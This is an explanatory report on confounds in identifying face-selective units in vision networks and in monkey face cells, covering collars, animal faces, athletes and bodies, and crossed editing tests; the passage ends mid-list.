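| Set | Faces with a collar | Non-faces with a collar | Face selectivity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale portraits and objects | 80% | 5% | 0.88 |
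| Colour portraits and other objects | 70% | 10% | 0.75 |
| Faces cropped at the chin, with some shirts on hangers among the non-faces | 0% | 20% | −1 |

The second set shows new people and objects, in colour, but the index hardly changes. The researcher could add ten more sets of portraits and only become more confident in the wrong label. Only the third set reveals the mistake, because faces and collars no longer always appear together in it.

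The same problem affects the trained networks that passed the test on new images. Neither image set that Prince, Konkle and Alvarez used has an animal category, so a unit that responds equally to people's faces and dogs' faces could pass the test on both sets.

Before using a second set of images, a researcher should count how often each suspected confound appears with and without a face, as for the first set. If collars appear in 80% of the face images in one set and 70% in the other, the second set can help show whether the first result was due to chance in which images were sampled, but it does little to show whether the unit is responding to collars instead of faces.

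## Responses to animals

A researcher can test whether a unit detects collars by cropping the collar out of a portrait. A response to a dog is harder to interpret because dogs' faces resemble people's. The unit that responds to the spaniel in the opening example may be detecting faces of any species, a simpler shape that faces share with many other things, or animals or their fur.

### Pictures that separate the explanations

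Most photographs of dogs show a face, a rounded head, a body and fur all at once. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher needs pictures that contain only some of these:

| Picture | Response if the unit detects faces of any kind | Response if it detects a shape common in faces | Response if it detects animals or fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal's head | Strong | Strong if the head is round, with dark eyes and nose | Strong |
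| Animal's body without the head | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Patch of fur | Weak | Weak | Strong for a fur detector |
| Cartoon face | Strong | Strong if an outline is enough | Weak |
| Object that looks like a face, compared with a similar object that doesn't | Stronger | Stronger if it has the shape | About the same |
| Round object, compared with an angular one | About the same | Stronger | About the same |

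All three explanations predict a strong response to an animal's head, so testing with one doesn't distinguish between them. Comparing several species is more informative. A unit that responds to animals because their faces resemble ours should respond most to monkeys, less to dogs and least to fish. A unit that detects animals in general should respond to all of these species, and a unit that detects fur should respond to monkeys and dogs but not to fish.

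Faces and face-like shapes are the hardest to separate, because a unit that detects two dark patches above a third, inside an oval, is already a crude face detector. Researchers can measure how much of a face must be present for the unit to respond. Moving the eyes, nose and mouth around within the same head keeps the oval and the dark patches but destroys their arrangement.

Suppose a unit's average response is 2 to ordinary objects, 10 to human faces, 8 to dogs' heads and 3 to dogs' bodies without heads. A dog's head then adds 6 to the response to ordinary objects, and a dog's body adds 1. If such contributions add up, fur explains at most about a sixth of the extra response to the head. If the unit's response is 5 to objects that look like faces and 3 to round objects, looking like a face adds 3 and being round adds 1, so the arrangement of the features affects this unit's response more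 than a round outline does. If cartoon faces produce a response of only 2, the unit probably also needs shading or a skin-like surface.

The comparison objects have to be chosen with care. A wall socket that looks like a face should be compared with another wall socket, and the two pictures should be about equally detailed. Hamilton, Stent and colleagues, in *Seeing Faces in Things*, worked out why detail matters. In one of their models, a pattern looks like a face if each of four regions (two eyes, a nose and a mouth) contains exactly one feature of the right kind and none of the other three kinds. If each kind of feature turns up at random an average of λ times per region, then:

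probability of a face = (λe^(−λ) × e^(−3λ))⁴ = λ⁴e^(−16λ)

The probability is highest at λ = 1/4, where it is about 1 in 14,000. At λ = 1 it is about 1 in 9 million, because a busy pattern nearly always has a wrong feature somewhere. It is also very low in a plain pattern, which has too few features. Hamilton and colleagues then asked people to count the faces in random noise, and people reported the most faces at an intermediate level of detail. Face detectors that the researchers had trained further showed the same peak.

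### Forty kinds of picture in networks and people

Janini and Cichy showed eight networks and 32 people 40 groups of pictures, which cover several of these tests. The networks' self-supervised training rewarded them for giving similar outputs for altered copies of the same photograph, such as one cropped and one in different colours, and different outputs for different photographs. The training did not use labels such as "dog".

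The whole test battery has 5,152 pictures. People viewed each group of pictures five times, in blocks of 20, while a scanner recorded activity in the fusiform face area. Janini and Cichy compared two groups in the networks only if the comparison had given the expected result in people.

| Comparison | Fusiform face area | Face-selective units in the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Round and angular objects | More to round | More to round in all eight |
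| Round and angular textures, such as bubbles and metal gratings | More to round | More to round in all eight |
| Whole animals and objects | More to animals | More to animals |
| Animal faces and objects | More to animal faces | More to animal faces |
| Objects that look like faces and matched objects | More to face-like objects | More to face-like objects |
| Cartoon faces and objects | More to cartoons | More to cartoons in one network, less in four |
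| Eyes alone and objects | More to eyes | More to eyes in four networks, less in three |

The result for face-like objects counts against the idea that these units merely detect fur or animals, because both the face-like pictures and the comparison pictures showed buildings, food and household objects. The preference for round objects suggests that simple shape also contributes. A general face detector should have responded to the cartoon faces, which were black line drawings, but the networks mostly failed that test. Janini and Cichy describe the networks' response to the shape of faces as incomplete.

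Texture also seems to play a part. Janini and Cichy turned pictures of animals and objects into texforms, as Baek and colleagues had done with faces. People's guesses about what the texforms showed varied widely, but both the fusiform face area and the networks' face-selective units responded more to texforms of animals than to those of objects. At least some of the response to animals therefore does not require a recognisable face.

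The evidence from texforms is weaker for small objects than for large ones. To test whether an effect was common among the networks, Janini and Cichy calculated the probability of getting at least as many significant results as they found if each network had a 5% chance of a false positive. They report a p-value of 0.0004 for animals against small objects, which is the probability of at least four false positives in eight networks, so the effect was probably significant in only about half of them.

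Size can also confound tests with animals, because their heads are often small in photographs. When Janini and Cichy shrank the pictures to a third of their width and height, the face-selective units still preferred faces to objects. But category had a clearly larger effect than size in only four of the eight networks. In the brain's fusiform face area, category had a larger effect than size.

Janini and Cichy again averaged all the face-selective units in a network, so these results may not describe any single unit. If half the units responded only to fur and the other half only to round things with dark patches, the group would prefer both animals and face-like objects, even though no single unit preferred both. The battery's headless bodies are also all human, so the preference for whole animals could come from the animals' faces, fur or body shape.

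### How sharply networks separate people from animals

Janini and Cichy compared animal faces with objects. In the preprint of their study of 35 networks, Dipani and Ratan Murty compared animal faces with human faces and reached a less favourable conclusion, that face-selective units exaggerate the difference between the two. In their conference abstract, they describe the fusiform face area's responses to human and animal faces as "comparable".

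To arrive at this comparison, they first looked for photographs to which one person's fusiform face area and one network's face-selective units responded very differently, and tried to work out what those photographs had in common. They then tested the idea on seven other people, ten other networks and new photographs, with 25 photographs of each kind per person. This second step protects the finding from the circular selection described in the previous section. It gave little support to a similar idea about human and animal bodies, so the test could reject a hypothesis.

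Their measure takes the difference between a network's responses to human and animal faces and subtracts the same difference in the brain. Suppose the fusiform face area's average response is 1.0 standard deviation above its mean across all the photographs a person saw for human faces, and 0.8 above it for animal faces. If the corresponding values in a network are 1.5 and 0.3, the difference is 0.2 in the brain and 1.2 in the network, so the network's difference is 1.0 larger.

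Measurement noise may account for some of this. It increases the spread of the brain's responses but not the network's, and dividing by a larger standard deviation makes every difference smaller. If half of the variance were noise, a true difference of 1.0 would shrink to √0.5 ≈ 0.71. Dipani and Ratan Murty corrected their correlations for noise, but they don't appear to have corrected the comparison of human and animal faces.

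The ratio of the gap between human and animal faces to the gap between human faces and objects is unaffected by noise, because noise shrinks both gaps by the same factor. If objects average 0 in the brain and −0.3 in the network, this ratio is 0.2 / 1.0 = 20% in the brain and 1.2 / 1.8 = 67% in the network.

The two studies probably disagree mainly because their questions differed, though differences in their networks or pictures could also contribute. Both results can be true of the same units. In the example, the network responds more to animal faces (0.3) than to objects (−0.3), as Janini and Cichy found, and separates human from animal faces more sharply than the brain does, as Dipani and Ratan Murty found.

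The two studies also used different pictures. Janini and Cichy showed only the animals' faces on a grey background, while Dipani and Ratan Murty used everyday photographs. People in such photographs often appear with clothes and furniture, and animals often appear with grass, so a unit that responds to clothes as well as faces would separate people from animals more sharply.

The choice of networks may matter too. Dipani and Ratan Murty tested the ten that best matched the brain from a varied collection, some of which had learned from labels or text. Learning from words such as "dog" and "man" directly trains a network to separate animals from people, and Janini and Cichy's networks didn't have this training. Neither study tests this explanation. But Janini and Cichy's battery includes human and animal faces on grey backgrounds, so comparing responses to them in the eight networks and the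 32 people would show whether the exaggeration remains with simpler pictures and without labels.

Earlier work also suggests that an object's appearance influences the brain more than it influences networks. Bracci et al. (2019) used objects that look like animals, such as a mug in the shape of a cow. The part of human visual cortex they studied responded to these objects more as it did to real animals than as it did to ordinary objects of the same kind. Networks grouped the mug with inanimate things. The study concerns whole patterns of activity, so it doesn't show how a face-selective unit would respond to the mug.

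### Training without faces or without animals

If a network has never learned from pictures of human faces, any preference it has for them must come from something else. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this with AlexNet in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*. A face detector and two human raters searched ImageNet for pictures with faces of people or other primates, and for cartoons and artworks with human-like features. The researchers removed these pictures, then dropped categories that had lost about half their images or more. The remaining 662,619 training images, in 736 categories, still included dogs and cats.

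Xu and colleagues then looked for filters in the fifth layer that responded more strongly to human faces than to any of 204 categories of non-faces. The network trained without faces had two such filters, and the ordinary AlexNet had four. Five other networks trained without faces had one or two each. A filter can therefore respond most strongly to human faces even if its network was never trained on them.

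The preference was much weaker, however. In the network trained without faces, the filters responded on average 1.29 times as strongly to faces as to the most effective non-face category. In the ordinary network, the ratio was 3.63. These ratios correspond to face selectivity indices of 0.13 and 0.57 against the strongest competitor. Xu and colleagues also measured how evenly each filter responded across categories:

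evenness = (average response)² / average of the squared responses

A filter that responds equally to everything scores 1, and one that responds to only one of 205 categories scores about 0.005. The average was 0.71 in the network trained without faces and 0.25 in the one trained with them, so the filters in the network trained without faces responded to a wide range of categories.

Turning the faces upside down reduced the response of the two most selective filters in the ordinary network but made no significant difference in the deprived network. A detector of upright dogs' faces should also respond more strongly to upright human faces than to inverted ones, because most photographed dogs are the right way up. The lack of this effect in the deprived network suggests that its filters respond to parts or textures that look similar either way up. The test used only 20 faces, but the difference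 between the two networks was statistically significant.

Some of the change may come from the smaller training set rather than the lack of faces, because the ordinary AlexNet learned from nearly twice as many images and 264 more categories. A better comparison would be a network trained after removing the same number of face-free images.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, trained five kinds of network on Caltech-256, a collection of objects in 256 categories, after removing the people. They trained another set of the same five after also removing the animals. They then retrained only the last layer of each network to sort pictures into faces and objects. Finally, they measured how often the networks mistook 300 face-like objects for faces, and how often they did the same with 300 ordinary pictures.

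Networks trained on images that included animals classified face-like objects as faces more often than ordinary pictures, by an average of 8 percentage points. Without animals in the training images, the gap was 5.4 points and was significant in only three of the five networks. Zhao and colleagues conclude that animals strengthen the effect but that it can develop without them.

The separate figures suggest a different reading:

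| Average over five networks | Animals in training | No animals in training |
|---|---|---|
| Face-like objects classified as faces | 36.6% | 38.6% |
| Ordinary pictures classified as faces | 28.6% | 33.2% |
| Difference | 8.0 points | 5.4 points |

Networks trained without animals classified slightly more of the face-like objects as faces. They also classified more of the ordinary pictures as faces, which narrowed the gap between the two sets. The ordinary pictures came from STL-10, where six of the ten categories are animals: birds, cats, deer, dogs, horses and monkeys. A network that has never learned from animals may confuse their faces with people's more often. Repeating the test with a comparison set without animals would show whether this explains the narrower gap.

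An earlier experiment in the same paper used networks trained on ImageNet. Zhao and colleagues say these networks had no experience of human faces because a later version of ImageNet blurs them. But most standard trained copies of these networks are older than that version, so they probably did learn from faces, which makes the networks trained on Caltech-256 better evidence.

### Training on animal faces

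Hamilton and colleagues gave a face detector, which is a complete network rather than a single unit, additional training on 22,451 animal faces from 334 species. The detector had already learned from WIDER FACE, a collection with nearly 400,000 human faces. After the additional training, they tested it on pictures of objects that look like faces.

They scored it by average precision, which summarises the precision at every hit rate the detector can reach. A perfect detector scores 100%. They tested two versions, built on different networks:

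| Further training | MobileNet version | ResNet-50 version |
|---|---|---|
| More human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Face-like objects | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal faces and face-like objects | 36.4% | 31.7% |

Animal faces improved the score more than any of the image distortions that Hamilton and colleagues tried, such as blur and noise. They estimate that animal faces closed about half of the gap between a detector trained on human faces and one trained on face-like objects. This is right for the ResNet-50 version, which gained 11.8 of 23.5 points, but the MobileNet version gained only 6.9 of 24.1 points, or 29%.

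Hamilton and colleagues suggest that people see faces in objects partly because our ancestors needed to notice animals. Their experiment shows that learning a wider range of faces can produce this side effect, but it can't show that evolution worked that way. Some of the improvement may also have a simpler cause, since a detector trained on animals should more easily find objects that resemble them. People who labelled the face-like objects judged that 21% of them looked like animals.

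The same response to a face-like object can depend on different features in different networks. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, trained five copies of VGG-16 on different combinations of tasks, including naming objects, recognising individual people and deciding whether a picture showed a face. They compared the networks with brain recordings from 22 people who viewed 32 real faces, 32 face-like objects and 32 matched objects.

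The networks that had learned to name objects matched the brain recordings best, with a peak correlation of 0.14 for the network trained only on objects and 0.13 for the one trained on both objects and individual people's faces. Adding faces to the training did not improve the match. But when Gupta and Dobs examined which parts of a face-like object led a network to classify it as a face, only the network trained on both tasks relied on features such as the "eyes".

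This may help explain why Janini and Cichy's networks responded so inconsistently to eyes. They had never learned to recognise individual people, a task for which eyes are useful. It also means that a response to a face-like wall socket isn't enough to show that a unit detects its "eyes". A researcher would need to cover the two holes and measure whether the response falls more than when they cover an equally large area elsewhere on the socket.

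### Face cells in monkeys

Neuroscientists have a similar debate about face cells, neurons in a monkey's visual cortex that respond more to faces than to other objects. Some of these cells also respond to clocks, fruit or a single eye. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) searched for the images that excited face cells most. Their program showed a monkey generated images, kept and combined the ones that produced the strongest responses, and repeated this many times.

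People who rated the resulting images judged them clearly different from real faces and only slightly more face-like than images evolved for other neurons. Ordinary photographs that people found more face-like tended to excite the cells more, but this relationship disappeared among the evolved images. Bardon and colleagues conclude that the cells respond to visual features and that "face" is a poor description of what they detect.

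An evolved image can show what can excite a cell, but a monkey would not see such an image outside the laboratory. If the image's features naturally occur mainly in faces, the cell's response can still be a useful signal that a face is present.

In *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) argue that face cells' responses to other objects are part of the neural code. They recorded responses to hundreds of objects in and around the areas where face cells cluster. The responses to non-faces alone were enough to predict how face-selective the neurons at a site were. Features from networks trained on general objects explained this link, while colour and simple shape did not.

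Suppose, for example, that a cell's response is 2 × roundness + 3 × the darkness of patches in the upper half of the picture. A face scores 0.9 and 1.0 on these features, so the response is 4.8. A clock scores 1.0 and 0.5, which gives 3.5, and a car scores 0.2 and 0.3, which gives 1.3. The same two weights produce the responses to the face and the clock, so the response to the clock isn't a mistake. Measuring the cell's responses to the clock and the car would help a researcher find those weights.

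Other recordings suggest that face cells do use a special code for faces, but only after a short delay. In the preprint *Rapid, concerted switching of the neural code in inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2023) found that the cells first respond with a code that applies to objects in general and helps to detect faces. Within about 20 milliseconds, for faces but not for other objects, they switch to a code that helps to tell one face from another. Averaging the whole response mixes the two stages, so the result can support either side of the debate, depending on which stage dominates.

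In the human recordings that Gupta and Dobs analysed, the brain's response to face-like objects also changes over time. It was most similar to the response to real faces about 165 milliseconds after the objects appeared, and most similar to the response to ordinary objects at about 255 milliseconds. Most of the networks in this report compute each unit's response only once per image, so their units cannot later switch to a code for faces.

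Vision models can still separate people from dogs by combining units. Suppose one unit responds with 1 to both human and dog faces, and another responds with 1 to dog faces only. A unit in the next layer that subtracts the second response from the first outputs 1 for a human face and 0 for a dog face. The model therefore uses the first unit to detect human faces, even though "human-face detector" would be the wrong name for it.

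## Responses to athletes, clothing and sports scenes

In the opening example, a photograph of a baseball pitcher activated the unit more than any portrait did. The easiest explanation to check is that the unit responded to a face that happened to be in the photograph, but it could also be responding to the uniform, the unusual pose, the field or, if there is one, the crowd.

### Checking for a small face

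The researcher finds the point in the photograph where the unit's response is highest, crops the photograph around that point and looks for a face in the crop. For ImageNet photographs, a program can also check whether the point falls inside one of the face boxes that Yang and colleagues released, which makes it practical to test thousands of images.

How often a unit's peak falls inside a face box needs to be compared with the average for other units in the layer, because photographers tend to place faces near the middle of the picture, where many other units may also peak. If a unit's peak falls inside a face box in 40% of the volleyball photographs that activate it most, that is good evidence that it responds to faces if the average for other units is 8%, but not if it is 35%.

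Someone should also look at the crops where the program finds no face box, because the boxes miss some faces. After workers had corrected the boxes, in samples of 50 images per category, five faces were still unmarked in volleyball, five in balance beam and two in basketball. A few boxes contain no face, because Yang and colleagues also asked the workers to mark nudity and other sensitive content and didn't distinguish the two kinds of box. In the "bikini" category, they found sensitive content marked in 25 of 1,350 images.

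A face at the peak doesn't prove that the unit responds to the face, so the researcher should also run the crop through the network by itself. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, use crops to compare pairs of networks. They cut each photograph into evenly spaced patches and enlarge each patch to the network's usual input size. The networks were trained on cropped images, so the patches should resemble their training images. But enlarging a patch also enlarges any face in it, so a unit that responds more strongly to large faces could respond to the crop even if it didn't respond to the tiny face in the original. Placing the crop on a plain background at its original size avoids this problem.

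Kondapaneni and colleagues, who study patterns across many units rather than single face-selective units, predict one network's responses from another's and then look at the images where the prediction is furthest off. A researcher could likewise predict a unit's response from the size of the largest face in each photograph, then look at the photographs the unit responds to much more strongly than predicted. If many of these show players from behind or shirts without a wearer, incidental faces don't fully explain the unit's responses.

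### Why the peak can be in the wrong place

In a deep layer, each value depends on a large part of the image. The width of that part grows from layer to layer:

new width = old width + (filter width − 1) × spacing

The spacing is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions in the layer below. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide, with a spacing of 4. The network then keeps only the highest value in each 3 by 3 block, which widens the area to 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels and doubles the spacing to 8. The second layer's filters are 5 positions wide, which widens the area to 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 pixels. Keeping only the highest values again widens it to 67 pixels and doubles the spacing to 16. Each of the next three layers has filters 3 positions wide and adds 2 × 16 = 32 pixels, so a value in the fifth layer depends on an area of 163 by 163 pixels, about half of the 227 by 227 pixel input.

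A unit takes input from an area of the image around the point where its response peaks, so a peak over a player's head can come from the shirt, the raised arms or the net behind the player. Pixels near the middle of that area usually have more influence because more connections lead from them to the unit, but a strong pattern near the edge can still matter. In a vision transformer, each patch's values can draw on every other patch from the first layer onward, so the peak's position is an even weaker guide to what caused the response.

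Units in the last hidden layers of AlexNet have no position in the image because they combine values from all of it. To find which part of a photograph such a unit responds to, a researcher has to cover parts one at a time and measure how much the response falls.

A map of a unit's responses also shows only where in a photograph the unit responds most strongly. If the peak is on a player's neck, the unit could be responding to the chin, the collar or the skin between them. A researcher has to change the photograph to find out which.

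### Crossing the face with the setting

The most useful test shows the same people with their faces visible or hidden, and in a sports setting or on a plain background. This gives four versions of each photograph. Imagine that a unit's average responses are:

| | Face visible | Face hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sports setting | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Plain background | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The face adds 0.3 in the sports setting (1.0 − 0.7) and 0.3 on the plain background (0.4 − 0.1). The sports setting adds 0.6 whether the face is visible (1.0 − 0.4) or hidden (0.7 − 0.1). The interaction is the difference between the face's two contributions, 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, so the effects of the face and the setting are additive.

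Ordinary photographs would exaggerate the effect of faces. If the face images show athletes and the other images show neither faces nor sport, the average responses are 1.0 and 0.1. The researcher would attribute the whole difference of 0.9 to faces, although two thirds of it comes from the sports setting.

Units that work in quite different ways can produce the same difference of 0.9:

| Unit | Face and sport | Sport only | Face only | Neither | Added by the face in sport | Added by the face on a plain background | Interaction |
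|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the two | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Needs both | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Responds fully to either | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

The response of the unit in the last row stays at 1.0 when faces in sports photographs are hidden, so a researcher who ran only that test would conclude that the unit ignores faces. With only portraits, the same unit would look like an excellent face detector. All four versions are needed to tell these units apart.

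The results should be reported as differences between the responses with and without a face, because the face selectivity index also depends on how strong the response is without one. For the unit in the first row, the face raises the response by 0.3 in both settings, but the index is 0.3 / 1.7 = 0.18 in the sports setting and 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.60 on the plain background.

Using the same photographs also makes the test more precise. If responses have a standard deviation of 0.3, comparing 50 photographs with a visible face to 50 unrelated ones without gives a standard error of 0.06. If the researcher instead hides the faces in the same 50 photographs, and the two sets of responses correlate at 0.8, the standard error falls to about 0.03, which is small enough to measure a contribution of 0.3 quite accurately.

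Many networks replace negative values with zero, which can create an interaction between face and sport that wasn't there before. Suppose a unit's sum is −0.4 for a plain background, −0.1 for a face on that background, 0.2 for a sports setting without a face and 0.5 for a sports setting with one. The face adds 0.3 in both settings. After negative values become zero, the face still adds 0.3 in the sports setting but adds nothing on the plain background. The researcher should therefore also record the values from before this step.

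A sports setting combines the clothing, the body, the ball, the court and the spectators. If the setting turns out to affect the unit's response, the same test can separate the effects of these elements. One pair of photographs could keep the player but replace the court, and another could keep the court but change a team shirt to a plain jumper. A photograph of a shirt on a hanger in front of a plain wall would test the response to clothing without a body.

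### What editing does to the picture

To hide a face, the researcher has to put something in its place, and the unit may respond to the replacement. Blurring leaves the most of the original face. Yang and colleagues used a blur radius equal to a tenth of the diagonal of the largest face box in the picture. If that box is 75 pixels wide and 100 high, its diagonal is 125 pixels and the radius is 12.5. This removes most of the detail in the eyes and mouth but leaves a skin-coloured oval with hair around it, which may be enough to activate a unit that detects a rough face shape.

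Yang and colleagues also blurred the edges of the edited area to avoid a visible border. For each pixel, they mixed the original with the blurred version:

new pixel = m × blurred pixel + (1 − m) × original pixel

Here m falls gradually from 1 inside the box to 0 outside it. The soft edge looks more natural, but it spreads the change further into the hair and the collar. If the unit's response then falls, the change to the collar may be partly the cause.

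Covering the face with a solid colour removes all the detail but introduces a rectangle. Yang and colleagues' results show that its colour matters. When they edited only the test images, the networks' average top-five accuracy was 90.7% on the original images, 89.6% with grey rectangles over the faces and 89.2% with blue ones. Both colours hide everything inside the rectangle, so the 0.4-point difference must come from the colour. If 17% of the test images contain a face, the difference is about 2.4 points on those images. The experiment measured the networks' answers, not the responses of single units, but the colour could easily affect units that feed into those answers too.

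In a vision transformer, a researcher can leave out a patch without replacing it. Kang and colleagues chose this method because networks can react to the replacement, an effect known as missingness bias. The method doesn't work in a standard convolutional network, which needs a value for every pixel.

Inpainting uses an image generator to fill the gap with something plausible. This leaves no obvious rectangle, but the generator may well paint a new face because it has learned that heads usually appear above shoulders. It can also change the shirt or the background nearby, so someone has to check every edited picture before using it.

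Pasting a player onto a plain background creates a sharp outline, and the lighting may no longer match the background. If only the pictures on plain backgrounds have such outlines, the researcher could mistake a response to the outline for an effect of the setting. Cutting the player out and pasting them back into the original photograph gives the sports pictures the same outlines.

Every edit needs a control edit of equal size elsewhere in the picture. Suppose a unit's response is 1.0 to the original photograph, 0.55 with a grey square over the face and 0.90 with a square of the same size over the floor. The square alone seems to lower the response by 0.10, so the face accounts for about 0.35 of the 0.45 drop. The control square should be about as far from the location of the unit's peak response as the face is, because the unit may hardly respond to a change at the edge of its receptive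 field. The square also shouldn't cover anything else that might excite the unit, such as the shirt or another face.

In the crossed test, the simplest solution is to put one square in every picture, covering the face in half of them and an unimportant area of the same size in the other half. Repeating the test with a second type of edit, such as blurring, shows whether the result depends on the type of edit.

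### Units that respond to faces and bodies

Van Dyck and Dobs (2025) reported the mixed units mentioned earlier in a short conference paper, *Deep Neural Networks Provide Insights into Distinct and Shared Selectivity*. They studied an AlexNet trained on Ecoset, an image collection meant to resemble everyday human experience more closely than ImageNet does. Face-selective units had to prefer faces to every other category in the localizer, including bodies. Mixed units had to prefer both faces and bodies to every other category. At most about 12% of the units in a layer were face-selective and about 2% were mixed.

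Van Dyck and Dobs tested the units on 100 new pictures each of faces, bodies and objects. The units kept their preferences but lay on a continuum between faces and bodies rather than in separate groups. A face-selective unit can therefore also respond strongly to bodies, as the unit in the opening example does.

The mixed units also carried information about both faces and bodies. Van Dyck and Dobs trained simple classifiers on equal numbers of units of each type. In the middle and later layers, face-selective and mixed units were better than body-selective and non-selective units for telling 100 people's faces apart. In the middle layers, body-selective and mixed units were better than the other two types for telling apart body parts, such as arms and legs.

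This is the most direct evidence here about units that pass a face test, and it makes it plausible that they respond strongly to an athlete's body. It doesn't show that they respond to shirts or sports halls, because the localizer had no category for either.

Dipani and Ratan Murty report a result about clothing, but it concerns body-selective units, not face-selective ones. They compared everyday photographs of people whose limbs were visible with photographs of people whose limbs were not. Limb visibility affected the networks' body-selective units more than it affected the extrastriate body area, a body-selective region of human visual cortex. As with animal faces, the researchers confirmed this on people, networks and photographs that they hadn't used to form the idea. In their conference abstract, they describe the brain region as only weakly sensitive to clothing and report that the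 networks' units did not reproduce this.

They suggest that the units rely too much on surface features such as exposed skin. The comparison can't test this explanation on its own, because long sleeves and trousers hide the skin, change the outline of the limbs and add fabric together. Photographs of the same person with bare arms, in a tight sleeve and in a loose sleeve would separate these three changes. The tight sleeve hides the skin but keeps the outline, and the loose one hides both.

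If exposed skin matters, it could also help explain why face-selective units respond to athletes. A face is mostly exposed skin, and so are a basketball player's arms and legs. The result for body-selective units does not establish this, but it is easy to test by changing a player's clothes in the photograph. Skin colour is unlikely to be the reason these units passed the localizer, because its pictures were greyscale, but smooth, evenly lit skin could have contributed.

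The unit that GPT-4V named "nfl team merchandise" shows that a network can have a unit for sports clothing, but the researchers didn't report testing whether it was face-selective, so it doesn't answer the question either.

### Face neurons that respond to hidden faces

The best evidence that a unit labelled face-selective can also respond to bodies comes from monkeys. Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020), in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, recorded from electrodes in the face areas of two macaques. Neurons in the main area they studied easily passed a conventional test of face selectivity. Their average face selectivity index was about 0.63 against non-faces. Against bodies, it was 0.77 in one monkey and 0.60 in the other.

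Such tests usually show one object at the centre of the small area of the visual field to which a neuron responds. Arcaro and colleagues instead moved large photographs around so that a different part of the scene fell on this area each time. The neurons responded to the place where a face should have been, even when a box, a basket or a paper bag covered the face. Responses to visible faces stood out from responses to the rest of the picture after 92 milliseconds in one monkey and 97 in the other. For covered faces, this took 119 and 139 milliseconds.

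A bit of visible neck or hair could have caused some of these responses, so Arcaro and colleagues edited the photographs to show the same object twice, once above a body and once somewhere else. The object produced a stronger response above the body. Comparing the two copies also controls for any response to the object itself.

They then ran a crossed test. At the position of the head, they showed a face, a face-shaped patch of random pixels, the outline of a face or an ordinary object, each with and without a body below:

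| At the position of the head | Without a body | Effect of adding a body |
|---|---|---|
| Clear face | Strong response | None that they could detect |
| Face-shaped patch of random pixels | Some response | Stronger response |
| Outline of a face | Some response | Stronger response |
| Ordinary object | No response | A response appeared |

A body therefore affected the response only when there was no clear face. This pattern is a less extreme version of the one in the earlier table, where a unit responds fully to either a face or sport. Suppose a neuron's response is 1.0 to a face with or without a body, 0.5 to an object above a body and 0.1 to the object alone. The face adds 0.5 when there is a body and 0.9 when there isn't, so the interaction is −0.4. Hiding the faces of whole people would make this neuron look less sensitive to faces than it is.

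Arcaro and colleagues turned headless bodies to eight angles and found that the neurons responded most strongly when the missing head would have fallen on the area they covered. This suggests the neurons weren't simply responding to a body in the lower part of the picture. But they also responded when the feet landed in that area, especially if the body was upside down, so part of the response may depend on a simpler cue, the end of a body.

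The study used only two animals. Arcaro and colleagues combined the responses from all the electrodes in an area, but they also found the effects at individual electrodes. The results show that a neuron can pass a strict face test and still respond to a body, because the usual test puts the body in the wrong place.

A network unit of this kind should be easier to find, because a convolutional network applies the same filter at every position. The unit's map would peak where the head of a headless body should be, and taking the map's highest value would include that peak. The unit would then respond strongly to headless bodies in a localizer and might be classified as mixed.

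Arcaro and colleagues also tested an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on 240 pictures in six categories. In the last two hidden layers, the response patterns to faces and headless bodies were unusually similar. In the final hidden layer, responses to a face and a body were almost as similar as responses to two bodies. Networks with shuffled weights didn't show this similarity, so it depends on training. The analysis compared whole layers, so it doesn't identify any face-selective unit that responds to bodies.

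They suggest that the overlap occurs because faces and bodies appear together in the training images and help predict the same labels. Faces are also common in images from categories such as "volleyball" and "military uniform", which would have the same effect for sports settings and clothing, but their experiment doesn't test this.

### An error or useful context

A response to a covered face is an error if the unit is supposed to indicate a visible face, but not if it is supposed to indicate a person's head. Arcaro and colleagues propose that the neurons' responses reflect a lifetime of seeing faces above bodies. Such responses can be useful when a picture is unclear.

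Suppose there is a face in 90% of the places directly above a body, but in only 2% of other places. A blurry patch looks three times as likely if it is a face as if it isn't. The probability that it is a face follows from the odds:

odds after looking = odds before looking × how much better a face fits the patch

Above a body, the odds that the patch is a face are 9 × 3 = 27 to 1, or a probability of 96%. Elsewhere, the odds for the same patch are (0.02 / 0.98) × 3 ≈ 0.06 to 1, or about 6%.

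When the picture of a face is sharp, the patch might fit a face 10,000 times better than anything else. The probability of a face is then over 99.99% above a body and about 99.5% elsewhere, so the body hardly matters. The monkey neurons showed a similar pattern, in that the body had a large effect when the face was unclear and none when it was clear.

Context helps a unit detect faces only when new images resemble the training images. A unit that has learned to associate sports halls with faces will respond to an empty hall, even though the picture contains no face. Product photos without people would cause the same problem for a unit that responds to shirts.

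Whether these responses are a problem also depends on the researcher's purpose. A researcher looking for people in photographs might welcome a unit that responds to players from behind, while one counting visible faces would have to treat each of these responses as a false alarm. In either case, the description should include the context, because "responds to faces and to the place above a body" gives researchers a testable prediction that "face-selective" alone doesn't.

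The crossed test can help distinguish useful context from a confound. If a unit uses the body to help detect faces, the body should matter most when the face is blurred or partly covered. A unit that detects shirts should respond to the shirt equally strongly whether the face above it is sharp, blurred or absent. Many units will probably fall between these two cases.

### Tools that mark part of the image

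Some programs try to mark the part of a picture that excites a unit, which can help a researcher decide what to edit. Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, designed one for exactly this kind of puzzle: why does a neuron that prefers one category respond to a picture from another? For a face-selective unit that responds to athletes, it would work like this:

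1. The program learns how to predict the responses to faces from the features in a trained network. Each feature gets a weight, which is large if the feature matters for the response.
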